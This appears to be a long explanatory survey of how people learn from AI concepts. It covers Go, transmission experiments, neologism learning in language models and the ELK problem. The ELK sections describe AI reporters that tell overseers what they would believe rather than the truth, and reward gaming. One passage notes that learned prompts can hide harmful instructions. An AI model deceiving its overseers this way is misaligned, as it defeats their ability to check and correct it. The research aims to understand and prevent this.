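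Of the 22 students who first tried to find the rules themselves, one succeeded. The other 21 correctly answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions about new cases. After they read Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Another 21 students saw the rules without trying to find them first and averaged 4.33, so practice on the first test cannot explain most of the gain. Some of the gain may reflect greater confidence, though. Five of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points, and students who scored less than that presumably left questions unanswered.

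Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. However, the students already had the concept of a grandparent and only failed to recognise it when it was disguised. The experiment shows that a machine can teach people a rule they would have missed, but not that it can teach them a concept no person has.

Such teaching can also do harm. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, studied people learning simple two-player games. Rules from a machine helped them if the rules stayed within certain limits on what people can take in, but rules outside those limits left them significantly worse at the game than if they had taught themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) expresses the hope that people will learn faster now that models can explain their moves in English, but *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations from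 language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy.

### A strategy passed down five generations

A machine's discovery becomes part of human knowledge only if people can pass it on without the machine. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested whether people can do this, using 1,155 participants and a game in which the obvious strategy is not the best one.

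A player makes ten moves through a network of 12 positions. Each link between two positions changes the player's score by −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and players see only the links that lead out of their current position. A player who avoids losses can collect 200 points on each move, for a total of 2,000. A player who first takes three losses of 50 points can reach the links worth 400 and earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

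The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. The other 15 contained only people. In five minutes of practice, the people in the first generation got through six networks and the machines through 1,000. More practice might not have helped the people much, because they avoided losses more strongly with each network they tried.

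From the second generation on, players first practised alone on two networks. They then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. They watched that player's moves, repeated them and tried the same network themselves. After four rounds of this, they solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

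| | Machines in first generation | People only |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score, second generation** | 1,887 | 1,482 |
| **Average score, fifth generation** | 1,815 | 1,586 |
| **Groups with the strategy in the fifth generation** | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| **Learners who described the strategy afterwards** | 39.8% | 1.9% |

Only one of the 600 people in the human groups discovered the strategy, and it spread from that person to four others. In the groups that began with machines, every player in the last generation had learned from a machine through a chain of teachers. The strategy disappeared from six of these groups before the end.

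The researchers counted a generation as having kept the strategy even if only its best player averaged more than 2,000 points. The average player in the last generation scored 1,815, less than a player could have earned by never taking a loss. The lead over the human groups also shrank from 405 points to 229 in three generations.

Every network was new to the players, so they did more than copy a route. Many could also describe the strategy, although the researchers did not pass these descriptions on. One player wrote, "Take a loss for the first three moves". Another, who had not learned the strategy, thought that choosing losses "makes no sense".

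But a player could do well by taking a loss whenever one was available. Brinkmann and colleagues had removed the roughly 9% of networks in which avoiding losses gave a higher score, so players never saw a network where this habit was the wrong strategy. The grandmaster study had the same weakness, because the concept being taught applied in every puzzle.

### When a discovery survives

Brinkmann and colleagues say that for a machine's discovery to change what people do, it must be hard for people to find, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and recognisably better than what they already do.

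Their pilot studies suggest that the first two conditions are hard to meet together. In the earliest version of the game, nobody found the strategy, and people could not repeat it even after seeing it. In the second, only four out of ten could reproduce it after explicit written instructions. When the researchers made the game easier, most people learned the strategy, but some found it without a machine. The researchers reached the final design after ten rounds of adjustment. The experiment therefore shows that suitable discoveries can exist, but not that they are common.

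A simulation shows why machines have an advantage in finding such strategies. Simulated people make ten attempts each, and only 1% of their attempts go towards the better strategy. If each attempt at the better strategy has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 20 generations of 20 people have about a 4% chance of finding it. A single machine that makes 1,000 attempts and devotes half of them to the better strategy has a 39% chance, and one that makes 100,000 attempts is almost certain to find it.

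Whether a strategy survives into the next generation depends heavily on whether learners can tell who is worth copying. In the experiment, 86.7% of learners chose the best scorer they could see. For a rough calculation, suppose only one of eight players knows the strategy, each learner sees five of the eight, and a learner who watches the player who knows it picks it up 45% of the time, the share of people who copied it without error in the last pilot. The chance that nobody in the next generation learns the strategy is then about 7% if learners always choose the best scorer they see, and about 63% if they choose at random.

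In the simulations too, strategies that were hard to pass on died out when scores were noisy or learners paid little attention to them. This mattered less if machines were present in every generation, because people could then relearn what they had lost, but it left the group dependent on its machines. Brinkmann and colleagues see a similar dependence so far on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because its predictions have not given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

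### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides evidence from outside the laboratory, with a clear date for the change and records of players' moves. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and early 2020. For each move, they used the program Leela Zero to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the program's choice. The average difference was 3.5 percentage points.

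AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 barely changed how well professionals played Go. They could study its moves, but not how it evaluated them. Their play clearly improved only after October 2017, when Leela Zero became publicly available and they could see its evaluation of any position and its reply to any move. Professionals who could not use such programs because they were doing military service did not improve, so a general trend in Go is unlikely to explain the improvement.

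The study concludes that people learn from a machine's reasoning and not from its actions alone. But the new programs also let players practise as much as they liked and ask about positions of their own choosing, and the study cannot separate these benefits from that of seeing the reasoning. The study uses "reasoning" to mean winning chances and sequences of moves. The programs offered no concepts in words, so players had to work out for themselves why a move was good.

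The professionals improved only in the first 50 moves of a game. From move 51 to move 140, they were as far behind the program as before. One would expect this if they had mainly memorised openings.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They judged the first 60 moves of each game against a stronger standard, the program KataGo. Players chose KataGo's preferred move about 40% of the time. The other 60% of moves also improved, which should not have happened if players had only memorised KataGo's preferred moves. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 about 99% of games no longer matched any sequence on record. Players also replied better to moves that departed from KataGo's preferred line.

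These results make it unlikely that players were just reciting whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorisation in general. A move that is not KataGo's first choice may be its second, which a player can also memorise. Go players also learn standard sequences for a single corner, and four familiar corners in a new combination would count as a new game. A player may even reply well to an opponent's mistake because they have studied that mistake with a program.

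The 2023 paper links the improvement to novelty, meaning that players left known sequences earlier. In its statistical model, the first new move of a game improved by 1.11 percentage points after superhuman programs arrived, compared with 0.60 for other moves. But first new moves had started out 0.61 points worse than other moves, and they remained slightly worse afterwards. Each game also has only one, so if all 60 moves count equally, first new moves account directly for about 3% of the total improvement, though they may also have led to positions that players handled better.

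Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train with KataGo every day and copy its moves instead of developing their own style. It also reports that the top player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the program's choices more than 37% of the time. This is poor evidence of copying, since Shin and colleagues found a match rate of 40% across all professionals, over a period that includes decades before such programs existed. Lantz's *go lives* reports that Shin Jin-seo has also beaten KataGo in two games out of three with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz calls a slight advantage, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Shin Jin-seo could hardly have done this with memorised openings alone, but the match does not show how much of his skill came from programs.

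The Go evidence suggests that professionals came to judge opening positions better, with help from memory. There is little sign up to 2020 that they understood the game as a whole any better.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A Go player can trust a strange move because the program that recommends it keeps winning, but mathematics has a stricter standard. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's models found proofs that passed a check in the programming language Lean before many mathematicians understood them.

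Each step of a proof in Lean must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The check doesn't depend on why the proof works, which steps contain the main idea or how it was found. The proof can therefore rely on concepts that no person has and still be certain to be correct.

Such a proof meets Michie's second criterion because it states in full what the machine found, but reading it may not help anyone prove other theorems. By contrast, people who used the Go programs got better even though the programs did not state what they had found.

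Long before language models, mathematicians cared about the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness and came from mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true.

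Researchers could measure how well people understand a machine's proof the way Muggleton and colleagues measured understanding of a rule. Some mathematicians would study the proof and others only the theorem, and both groups would then attempt related problems that the theorem alone does not solve. If those who studied the proof did no better, it would have shown them that the theorem is true without giving them a method they could use on related problems.

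People also still need to understand the theorem's concepts well enough to check that its definitions mean what mathematicians intend, because the kernel guarantees only that the conclusion follows from those definitions. If someone defined "prime number" in Lean so carelessly that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that every prime number is equal to 7, because there would be no counterexample.

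### Why a plan is harder to check

The way proof checkers work suggests a limit on how far people can supervise AI systems whose concepts they don't share, but this is an inference, not a finding of the studies above.

If an AI system proposes a plan to shorten waiting times at a hospital, software can check the arithmetic and a trial can test some of the predictions. Neither can establish that the plan is good, because nobody has a definition of "good" from which this would follow. The hospital could use a definition that a computer can check, such as an average wait of less than two hours, but then a plan that met this target by discouraging frail patients from coming would pass. The careless definition of a prime number has the same problem, but mathematicians agree on which numbers are prime, so they can test a definition on 7 and 9. People disagree about what good care is, and they can't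 list everything that matters to them in advance.

Scores also made learning possible in the transmission experiment. Learners could choose the machine as their teacher before they understood its strategy, because they could see its score and only the score counted. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that people may have good reasons, including ethical ones, for leaving some strategies unexplored. The reluctance to accept losses was a mistake in their game, but a similar reluctance in the hospital might be the only sign that the score leaves something out.

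If a plan is reversible and its effects appear quickly, people can try it on a small scale and judge the results. Otherwise, they have to understand the machine's reasons well enough to evaluate the plan themselves, or find a way to get honest answers from the machine even when they cannot check them.

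## New words for concepts that people and language models do not share

Go professionals improved by studying with superhuman programs, but the programs did not name the ideas behind their moves. If an idea had a name, players could ask about it, combine it with others and pass it on. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems need new words, or *neologisms*, for each other's concepts.

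### What makes a new word useful

People can describe a concept without having a word for it, but a long description is awkward to reuse. Without the word "house", for example, people could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

A useful word, such as "doomscroll", is specific enough to be informative and general enough to fit many situations. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to almost everything and so conveys very little. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim see the same two extremes in AI research. A complete map of a network's circuits is too detailed for anyone to use, and a benchmark score gives too little information to predict what the network will do next. The learner must also be able to understand the concept, which is why they think world-class players were good students for concepts from AlphaZero.

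New words may also keep researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017, OpenAI described a single network unit that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests the network's concept is the human one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call it sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that the two probably differ. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes similar advice from the 1970s, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested naming the parts of a program with meaningless strings such as "G0034" and then checking whether anyone still believed the program understood anything. Such labels only warn researchers of a possible difference, which they still have to identify.

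### Adding one word to a frozen model

A language model first turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, the word's *embedding*. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) *Neologism learning* adds one embedding and changes nothing else:

1. Freeze the model, so that training cannot alter any of its existing numbers.
2. Add a word to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word, such as "ensure".
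3. Write prompts that contain the new word, and pair each with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that does not.
4. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the chosen responses.

For a response y, let r(y) be the increase in the logarithm of its probability since training began. Training minimises

−log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) − log σ(β · r(chosen)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant, here 0.2. The first term alone would be satisfied if the chosen response became less probable and the rejected one fell even further. This happened in early experiments, and the model's text fell apart. The second term prevents it by rewarding an increase for the chosen response.

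Because the rest of the model stays the same, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent from the prompt.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim first taught the small model Gemma 2B a word for keeping to a requested length. The ordinary model never wrote enough when they asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. They then replaced "ensure" in "Ensure that the response is between…" with a new word trained on 700 instructions, and many more answers reached the right length. The quality of the answers is less impressive. In their printed example, the ordinary model's tiramisu recipe is 344 words too short. The recipe written with the new word reaches the required length, but it lists ladyfingers among the ingredients and never uses them.

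Another word stood for variety. The researchers tested it by asking Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number in 100 attempts, while random guessing has a 69% chance in ten. With the word in the prompt, the guesses varied much more and the chance of success rose sharply. A random number generator solves this toy problem better, but the word had been trained on general instructions and not on guessing games, so what the model learned carried over to a new task.

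A third word, good_M, was meant to convey a concept in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma rated its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on its highest- and lowest-rated answers to the same questions. Requests for "extremely good_M" answers produced an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". In response to the second kind of request, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe on the grounds that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers, so the word did reveal one kind of answer that the model rates poorly.

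### The word "lack"

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked whether a model could also explain a word it had learned, and called such an explanation a *self-verbalisation*. In an early experiment, they trained a new word on one-sentence answers, using prompts that ended "Give me a … answer". They then asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for ten synonyms for the word.

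The model replied with a made-up claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and offered words including "no", "lack", "absence" and "void". The researchers had hoped for something like "concise". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the project, they took the reply for a negative result.

Then they put "lack" into the prompt in place of the learned word, a test they call *plug-in evaluation*. Asked for a recipe for tiramisu and "a lack answer", Gemma wrote: "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Across the test questions, the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed

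(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) ≈ 65%

of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples. The learned word closed 98%. The blog post adds that asking Gemma in plain English for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone.

The effect also appeared in a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where asking for a "lack" answer reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that people consider unrelated to another word but that has a similar effect on machines. However, Google makes both models, so the connection may come from similarities in their training rather than from anything machines share in general.

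An arbitrary odd word would probably not have had the same effect. In a later version of the experiment, the model offered "record" as a synonym, and using it left the length unchanged at 42.8 sentences. Randomly chosen words would be a better comparison.

"Lack" was useful as an instruction even though the explanation that came with it was false. Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description produces the right behaviour in the model, not whether the description is true or whether a person reading it understands the concept.

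### How well models explain their words

Hewitt and colleagues repeated the procedure with seven concepts. For each, they collected single-word synonyms and asked Gemma twelve open questions, such as what the new kind of answer is like. Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the replies into one long instruction. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed. Figures above 100% mean the behaviour was stronger than in the training examples.

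| Concept | Learned word | Long description | Best synonym | Most common synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long answer** | 36% | 39% | 24% | −1% |
| **Short answer** | 105% | 110% | 58% | 36% |
| **Single sentence** | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| **Frequent use of "like"** | 103% | 32% | 5% | 2% |
| **Flattery** | 103% | 100% | 33% | 17% |
| **Refusal** | 95% | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| **Wrong answer** | 103% | 127% | 24% | 13% |
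| **Average** | 92% | 83% | 39% | 25% |

The long descriptions look almost as good as the words themselves, but Gemma's replies to the questions often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it, so Gemini could have worked out the concept from these examples rather than from the descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

Some of the apparent machine-only synonyms may be left over from the words whose embeddings were copied to create the new ones. The new word for wrong answers started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini", which look closer to "single" than to "wrong". The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "identical" and "accurate" itself. Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap, so that starting word was less neutral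 than the researchers intended. The starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the word for long answers also started as "accurate" but produced "extensive" and "lengthy".

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found the same weakness in a model that handles images. The researchers trained one to three new tokens, starting from the embedding of a blank space, to help the model find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs. When asked directly what the tokens meant, the model usually treated them as blank spaces. Asking it to describe the objects in the picture, with the tokens in their usual place in the prompt, worked better. But instructions based on these descriptions scored 12.5 out of 100 at finding objects, barely more than the 12.2 for descriptions made without the tokens. The tokens themselves scored 14.7, so most of their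 benefit was lost in the English descriptions.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports much better results in a setting where the correct explanation was known in advance. Hu and colleagues told a model to love a certain animal and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained 128 new embeddings that made a copy of the model without that instruction more likely to write the same numbers, and asked the copy to put those embeddings into words. It often gave a stock reply such as "You are a helpful assistant", so they built up each explanation sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predicted the numbers. The final explanation named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that searched for a suitable prompt without asking the model were run 20 times each and never named it.

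So a model can sometimes put into words a pattern that people cannot see in the data. But loving cats is an ordinary human concept that English can describe, so the experiment can't show what a model would say about a concept that English has no words for.

Asking the model is still better than the older shortcut of looking up the existing words closest to a learned embedding. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained embeddings that made GPT-2 perform one task while their closest words spelled out an unrelated text that the researchers had chosen. Accuracy was within about 2% of the best they could achieve without this restriction. One of their prompts classifies the sentiment of a review while appearing to contain an instruction to reverse it. The closest words can therefore be unrelated to what a learned prompt makes the model do, and someone could exploit this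 to hide a harmful instruction behind a harmless one.

### Whether ordinary language is enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a long enough description in existing words might capture any concept, but they argue for new words because these are shorter and easier to combine.

Most of their experiments cannot show whether new words are needed, because the concepts came from English. To create the examples of short answers, the researchers told a strong model to be as concise as possible. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, and tested whether learned words worked better than the plain instructions used to generate the examples. For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren,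 the instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the word.

Park and colleagues also found that the words combined badly. When they used both in one prompt, the score for child-friendliness fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues had a similar problem with words trained in a single sentence pattern. When prompts asked for two concepts at once, these words closed an average of 52% of the gap, compared with 76% for words trained in a variety of sentences. A learned embedding apparently has to be trained in many contexts before it behaves like a word.

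A strong model may not need training to use a new word. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a made-up word in the prompt and asked models to use it correctly. Across five concepts, this closed 96% of the gap for Gemini-2.5-Flash but only 46% for Gemma, compared with 101% when Gemma learned the words through training.

New words are more useful when a concept has no convenient English description. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word, "likely", for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the learned word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. Part of the word's meaning seems to be brevity, since 63% of the "likely" answers were also short. When the researchers asked for answers that were both "likely" and full of numbers, only 4% were short, and the success rate for "likely"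 fell to 24%. That was still more than double the 11% achieved with examples in the prompt, so the word had captured something besides length, but it remains unclear how to describe this in terms a person could use.

### When a missing concept makes the others clash

People have to notice that a concept is missing before they can name it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for places where familiar concepts seem to contradict each other. Their example is a traveller who believes the earth is flat and tracks position by the distance to each pole, measured parallel to the ground. The traveller expects that getting closer to one pole always means getting further from the other. This holds on the surface of a round earth, but going straight down shortens both distances at once.

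| | To the North Pole (km) | To the South Pole (km) |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| **After walking 1,000 km north** | 7,000 | 13,000 |
| **After descending a tenth of the way to the earth's centre** | 7,200 | 10,800 |

The descent brings both poles closer, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth on a round earth.

To find such cases in a neural network, Parisini and colleagues compare directions in its latent space. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to a direction that has no name yet. All three lie between −1 and 1. The concepts are *frustrated* if

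sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

Suppose the two distances usually move in opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.6, and their similarities to the unnamed direction are −0.4 and −0.3. The product of these last two similarities is 0.12, which is positive, while Z is negative. The unnamed direction therefore pushes the two distances the same way, even though they normally move in opposite directions. The size of the product measures how strong the frustration is.

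The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the network's answer when it is nearly undecided. In simulations of a search for buried treasure, with 50 runs for each shape of the earth, frustration measured this way was significantly higher on a round earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005). With an ordinary geometric measure of similarity, the difference was not significant (p = 0.118). Parisini and colleagues conclude that only the weighted measure detects frustration, but a significant result with one measure and a nonsignificant result with the other do not establish that the two measures differ.

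They also detected frustration in real language and image tasks. When they added the missing concept to a model that reasons with human concepts, that model's representation of the known concepts changed to match the network's more closely. Three similarities of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.3 can occur together, so a frustrated trio hints that a concept is missing but is not a logical contradiction. In general, the method only identifies a direction, and someone still has to work out what it means, such as depth.

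### Having the model teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes that the model should help people with this last step through conversation. The model would keep track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations without being asked. A chess program that could talk might introduce a concept called "super_chess_37", detect that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and choose puzzles accordingly. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero, by contrast, had only example positions to study. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so there are no results yet on how well such lessons would work.

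The experiments with new words did not test whether people understood the words. A simple test for good_M would be to ask people who had learned it to predict how Gemma will rate answers they have not seen. Someone who expected a polite refusal to score well would fail this test, even if the word steered the model effectively.

Lessons in conversation are hard to evaluate because each student's replies shape the conversation, so no two students get the same lesson. The paper suggests that language models could sometimes stand in for students. However, a model may do well with a concept that people find puzzling. Gemini responded to the word "lack" much as Gemma did, so it would have done well as a student even though the concept puzzled the researchers.

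The approach also depends on a cooperative teacher. For high-stakes uses, where a model might deceive, the paper recommends examining the model's internals instead. It also suggests combining the two by altering a model's activations while asking it to explain what has changed. Researchers would know what they had altered, so they could check that part of the explanation without trusting the model.

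## Asking a machine what it knows when its concepts are not ours

People often want a machine's answer in their own terms, without having to learn the concepts it used to reach that answer. It is hardest to know whether the answer is honest when nobody can check it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presents this problem through a thought experiment about a diamond.

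### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a *predictor*, a model that predicts what a camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

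The predictor can forecast this video correctly only if something in its computation reflects the swap. Christiano and colleagues call this *latent knowledge*. They want to extract it with a *reporter*, an extra component with access to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Extra cameras would also help for a while, but people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

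The obvious way to train a reporter is on situations simple enough that people know the right answer, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's inferences into human terms. The *human simulator* infers from the video alone what a person watching it would conclude.

In simple situations the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favour either. When a thief makes a fake good enough to fool the person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there. If the people who label the training data sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

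### Two models of one room

The predictor may have no variable for "the diamond is in the room", because its *ontology*, the set of things and properties in its model of the world, may not include diamonds or rooms. This makes translation harder. Christiano and colleagues give a mild example in which a person distinguishes a few places where the diamond could be, such as the vault or the robber's pack, while the predictor records what is at every position (x, y, z). A short program can translate by checking each position. In a more serious *ontology mismatch*, the two models contain such different things that a statement in one has no obvious translation into the other. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases, in which much of a network's computation resembles nothing people would recognise as a concept.

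Some notation makes the problem more exact. A person's world model consists of a set S of possible courses of events, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each would produce. The machine's model has its own S′, P′ and O′. The two models share only the observations, which here are videos. Given a video ω and a question q, the human simulator computes

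Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)),

which is what an ideal reasoner with the person's model would reply. The direct translator computes

Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))),

where c is a dictionary that converts the machine's states into the person's.

Suppose the diamond is fixed to a revolving hatch with two sides, A and B. One side faces the room and the other faces a tunnel outside. The machine has a variable for which side faces the room and another for which side carries the heavier load, but none for the diamond. During training, the side without the diamond is empty. Later, a thief attaches a lighter glass copy to the empty side, so the camera shows a stone whichever way the hatch is turned. The last three columns give the reporters' answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

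| Side facing room | Heavier side | Camera in training | Camera later | Direct translator | Human simulator in training | Human simulator later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | Stone | Stone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A** | B | Nothing | Stone | No | No | Yes |
| **B** | A | Nothing | Stone | No | No | Yes |
| **B** | B | Stone | Stone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither variable alone gives any information about the diamond. When side A faces the room, the diamond may or may not be there. The dictionary has to compare the two variables and return "yes" when they match. Someone who searched the machine's variables one at a time would not find one that means "the diamond is in the room".

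Knowing that fakes exist helps the person very little. Suppose they start out 90% sure that the diamond is in the room, with a 9.9% chance that the hatch is empty and a 0.1% chance that it holds a fake. When they see a stone, they should be 90/90.1 ≈ 99.9% sure that it is the diamond. The human simulator will report the same confidence, even if the predictor has inferred that the stone is glass.

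In this example, c is a one-line rule, but for a predictor with millions of variables it could be extremely long. The human simulator doesn't need c, only the person's P and O. A training method that favors simple reporters may therefore wrongly select the human simulator.

Even a perfect translation of a machine's concepts into human ones loses whatever has no human counterpart. If a plan relied on tiny machines of a kind nobody had imagined, the translator might report that people were in control, because the human model had no state in which the tiny machines were in control. One reply is that events people cannot conceive of are harmful only if they have consequences people can conceive of, such as an injury or a systematic bias in their decisions. The translator could report those consequences, but only if the machine had inferred them and someone asked about them.

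### Training proposals and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test proposals with a game between a "builder", who suggests a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for any possible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, so a rejected method isn't guaranteed to work, but it might still work in most situations.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label the data with what the operator knows. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would give wrong answers in training. But a reporter could imitate an ideal observer, one who checks for every trick that a person could invent. In training, this reporter would make mistakes only when the trick also fooled the predictor, so it would do as well as the direct translator. It would still miss a trick that exploited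 physics no person understands.

People could try to close this gap by improving their own understanding. AI assistants might speed up science, but acquiring knowledge by training a network can take fewer resources than any process that produces explanations. Christiano and colleagues expect that a model able to explain why a protein folds as it does would take far more resources to train than a future version of AlphaFold that only predicted the result. A bolder proposal is to search directly for the change to people's world model that would most improve their predictions. People would then adopt the new model and use it to label the data. The counterexample is ontology mismatch, in which the best model for prediction contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". A person who used such a model could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond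 was there.

Other proposals penalise the human simulator for how it works. It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might eliminate the simulator. This could work with a small predictor, but the dictionary can keep growing as the predictor does, while the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model. If the predictor represented the vault as physical fields, the dictionary would have to define atoms, molecules and solid objects in terms of fields before it could define "diamond".

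Checking for consistency looks more promising. If a reporter mentions tampering that people could see but omits nearly identical tampering that they couldn't, it is probably simulating a person. A bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent, but this could require more computation than translating directly. Christiano and colleagues concede that their argument against this proposal is far from conclusive.

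The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator gives the same answer in any two situations that look the same, while the direct translator can tell them apart, so this reward could favour the translator. However, a bad reporter could get the same reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. In the hatch example, it would answer "no" about once in 900 times when the camera showed a stone, regardless of where the diamond was.

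In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### What feedback on answers can guarantee

Part of the difficulty would remain even if people and machines shared all their concepts. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume that people and machines describe the world with the same variables, and that an evaluator rewards answers it believes are true. They call an agent *robustly capable* if it acts optimally under every possible change to its environment.

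They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts on computer programs. Even if every verdict is correct, the model may learn to predict either whether a program works or whether the engineer would think so. These predictions differ only when a program has a bug that the engineer would miss.

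The result for flawless feedback applies to training methods that don't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. Real training does distinguish between them, for example because it tends to favour simple solutions. The theorem therefore shows that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the machine's internals. Friedl and colleagues note that ontology mismatch would raise a further problem, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be when the question has no counterpart in the machine's model.

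### Whether a limited set of examples can fix the translation

People can label only a limited set of cases, and one argument suggests that no method could safely extend every such set. Suppose that, given any set of correctly labelled cases, a method produced a reporter that never output "yes" when the diamond wasn't in the room and correctly output "yes" in at least one case that people could not label. People could then add that case to the set and apply the method again. If suitable predictors were always available, this process could stop only when the reporter's output was correct in every case.

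A method with both properties seems impossible, because some answers depend on what people value. Suppose an operation turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use ordinary food. The same change to a diamond would bother nobody. To judge what counts as "healthy" or as a "diamond" in such cases, a reporter would need to know why people care about dogs and diamonds, but the original labels covered only plain matters of fact. Nobody has yet turned this argument into a formal contradiction.

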